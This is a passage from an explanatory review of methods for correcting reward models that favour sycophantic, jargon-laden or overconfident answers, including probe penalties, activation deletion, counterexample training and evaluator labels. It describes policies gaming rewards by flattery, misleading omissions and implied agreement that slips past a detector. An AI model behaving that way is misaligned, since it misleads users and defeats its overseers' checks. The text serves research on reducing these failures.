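In that experiment, reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and outputs a score for some property. Their probe used the reward model's activations to score each answer for sycophancy, and they subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward.

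The probe was trained on about 400 labelled examples. The first set contained only matters of opinion, which would have taught the probe to penalize all agreement, even agreement that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

In the test, a model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and best-of-N selection chose among up to 32 comments. With the original reward model, comments depended more on the user's taste as N grew, but with the penalty they depended on it less. A second reward model already reduced this flattery without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

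The test was fairly easy for the probe because one of its four training sets also consisted of comments on poems. The test also could not show whether the penalty discouraged justified agreement, because liking a poem is neither correct nor incorrect.

Fein and colleagues did find such a drawback. They removed information from the reward models instead of subtracting a penalty. They subtracted the average activations for blunt answers from the average for hedged ones, and treated the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then deleted the component of each new answer's activations along that direction. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five reward models. When a reward model could identify the right answer, it still favoured the blunt version. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

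The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. In the reward models, agreement with the user seems hard to separate from useful signals, as one would expect if most users in the training data were right.

Style is easier to remove. *SteerRM* (2026) uses paired answers to find and suppress internal features that respond to presentation, which raised accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a similar method that resets the neurons most closely linked to five surface features to their median values. Models trained on the resulting preferences were more truthful, which suggests that the reward models had scored some false answers above true ones because of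 their presentation.

### Training on counterexamples

Developers can also retrain the reward model on pairs in which the losing answer has the misleading feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and kept the original winner. The new training data thus included, for example, worse answers that still lost after jargon was added.

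After the new training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mainly because it fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new training widened that gap. This is a failure if the aim is to copy people, but it may be an improvement if the aim is to resist flattery. The pairs can't show whether it is an improvement, because they had no known true and false answers.

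A developer could target a credulity weakness by training the reward model on pairs that set a plain true answer against a false one with a tempting feature, such as citations or agreement. In other pairs, the true answer would need to have that feature, or the reward model might simply learn to penalize it.

### Rewarding honest confidence and supported claims

When the right answer is known, a developer can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One standard formula is

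reward = 1 − (c − y)²

where c is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are right 60% of the time. Claiming certainty earns an average of 0.60, whereas stating 60% earns 0.76, the highest average possible. The formula needs a companion, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn full marks. Adding a reward for being right removes that loophole.

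Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label that ordinary reward models scored highest matched the models' actual accuracy. The match was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.35. Deleting the directions linked to these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but a stronger deletion lowered it to 0.01, presumably because it also removed real information about confidence.

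For claims with a written source, the developer can use a program to check each claim against the source and reward the model for those the source supports. Chandna and colleagues used a simple form of this when they repaired Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

The size of the penalty for a false claim affects what the model leaves out. If a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses k points, and an omitted one earns nothing, then including a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being true exceeds k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 80% when k = 4. Suppose it is 90% likely that a medicine works and 60% likely that long-term use damages the liver. When k = 4, a model maximizes its expected score by mentioning the benefit and omitting the warning. The answer then contains fewer doubtful claims but is more misleading. Rewarding the model for covering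 the important points would help, if the developer knows what they are.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

The corrections described so far change the score. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, leave a flawed score unchanged and add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a stricter evaluator than any the model has seen, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

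They tested this on one-digit addition. A user proposed an answer, and a seven-billion-parameter model had to say whether it was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

When s is above 1, confirming a wrong sum earns more than correcting it. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt gave the value. The final test used a label of 0%.

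Models trained without labels wrongly confirmed the user's answer 47.9% of the time, almost the same as before training, and models trained with random labels did so 47.6% of the time. Accurate labels lowered the rate to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. The model learned to follow the accurate labels in six of nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The test favored the method. Evaluators with s below 1 already rewarded corrections, so the model only had to extend a pattern from its training. Without labels, if the values of s were evenly spread, confirming a wrong sum earned as much reward on average as correcting it, so training provided little incentive to improve. The model could presumably also do one-digit addition, and a label can't elicit an answer that a model is unable to work out.

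Harris and colleagues' second experiment, on political writing, was harder in one respect because every training example was slanted. Labels naming the slant, followed by an "UNBIASED" label at the end, raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model, with no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels reversed less than half of the drop.

For ordinary training on approval, developers could add labels stating that the evaluator had three minutes and no source, or had asked the question themselves. They already know such facts about their data. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained with these labels would give more truthful answers when the prompt describes a careful expert.

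### Whether AI judges share human weaknesses

AI judges can favor flattering answers even though they have no feelings to flatter. Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The human participants had not written the prompts, so the praise was not aimed at them.

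AI judges are also sensitive to labels unrelated to an answer's quality. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges tended to choose answers labelled as recent over answers labelled as old, but rarely mentioned the date in their explanations. Reading a judge's explanations would therefore not reliably reveal the problem. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 points. Developers can remove such labels, but a model in training could learn to write similar cues into its answers.

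People discount advice from someone who profits from it, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked models to rate how trustworthy a speaker was, how much the speaker stood to gain and how good the recommended product was. They compared the product ratings with those a formula for rational trust predicted from the other two ratings. In short invented scenarios, four leading models followed the formula closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Models trained to reason at length followed it less closely, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.72.

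On 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. They were lower for long messages than for short ones, perhaps because other details crowded out the speaker's motive. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, but no correlation exceeded 0.31. A prompt could also remind an AI judge that the answers come from a model trained to win approval. As with human evaluators, the reminder would help only if it led the judge to check the claims.

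Some AI judges are also strongly biased towards accepting text as genuine. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. GPT-4.1 labelled 92.5% of the reviews genuine and caught only 14% of the fakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the opposite bias, labelling only 30.5% genuine. OpenAI's o3 was nearly neutral and was right 73.5% of the time, far above the 54% that people typically achieve when judging lies in other settings.

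When a user then contradicted each verdict, all six models called more reviews genuine and became less accurate. The reported average loss was 6.3 points, but the paper's counts of changed answers imply about 13, so the actual size is unclear. All these judges are old, and the differences between them matter more than any single figure. A developer can't assume that an AI judge is more or less credulous than a person, and has to test the particular judge on pairs with known answers.

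### Where a penalty sends the falsehood

A penalty on one feature does not change the rewards for other features. Suppose 70% of a base policy's answers are honest and score 0, 20% contain a false claim and score 1, and 10% mislead by omission and score 0.8. The table shows the result of training at β = 3, with and without a penalty of 1 point for false claims.

| | Honest | False claim | Misleading omission |
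|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Trained, no penalty | 12% | 69% | 19% |
| Trained, with penalty | 35% | 10% | 55% |

In this hypothetical example, the penalty makes honest answers more common but also nearly triples the share of misleading omissions. A fact-checker looking only for false statements would miss the omissions and judge the penalty very successful. No experiment has yet tracked false claims turning into omissions during training. But Costello and colleagues' persuasion experiments show that omissions can mislead people much as false claims do, since models whose claims were highly accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories.

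*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a different shift in a real training run. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model with a public reward model and subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

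The extra confidence probably arose because hedges add words and reward models score them lower anyway. That does not fully explain the fall in accuracy, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work things out. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change.

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Replies that supported the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreement needs an explanation. But in the training run, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

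Such shifts are hard to detect by testing the reward model alone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem or overshoots, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof applies the same correction to the same reward model but varies the base policy. The test results are the same, but training improves one policy and worsens another because the policies write different answers for the reward model to choose between. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

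The detector behind a penalty can fail in the same way. Suppose a base policy agrees with a user's error in 30% of its answers, and agreement scores half a point more than correction. A half-point penalty would cancel that advantage if the detector caught every agreeing answer, but it misses 5% of them, perhaps because the agreement is only implied. At β = 1, training raises agreement to 31%. At β = 10, agreement reaches 78% and the detector catches only 11% of it, down from 95%, because training has made the agreeing answers it misses much more common. Shapira and colleagues warn of this danger because a model can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating that it is true.

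Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, on at least two base policies, and measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. To test for falsehoods, a developer would also need to measure omissions and have people look for agreement that the detector missed. The test would still cover only the features that someone thought to measure.
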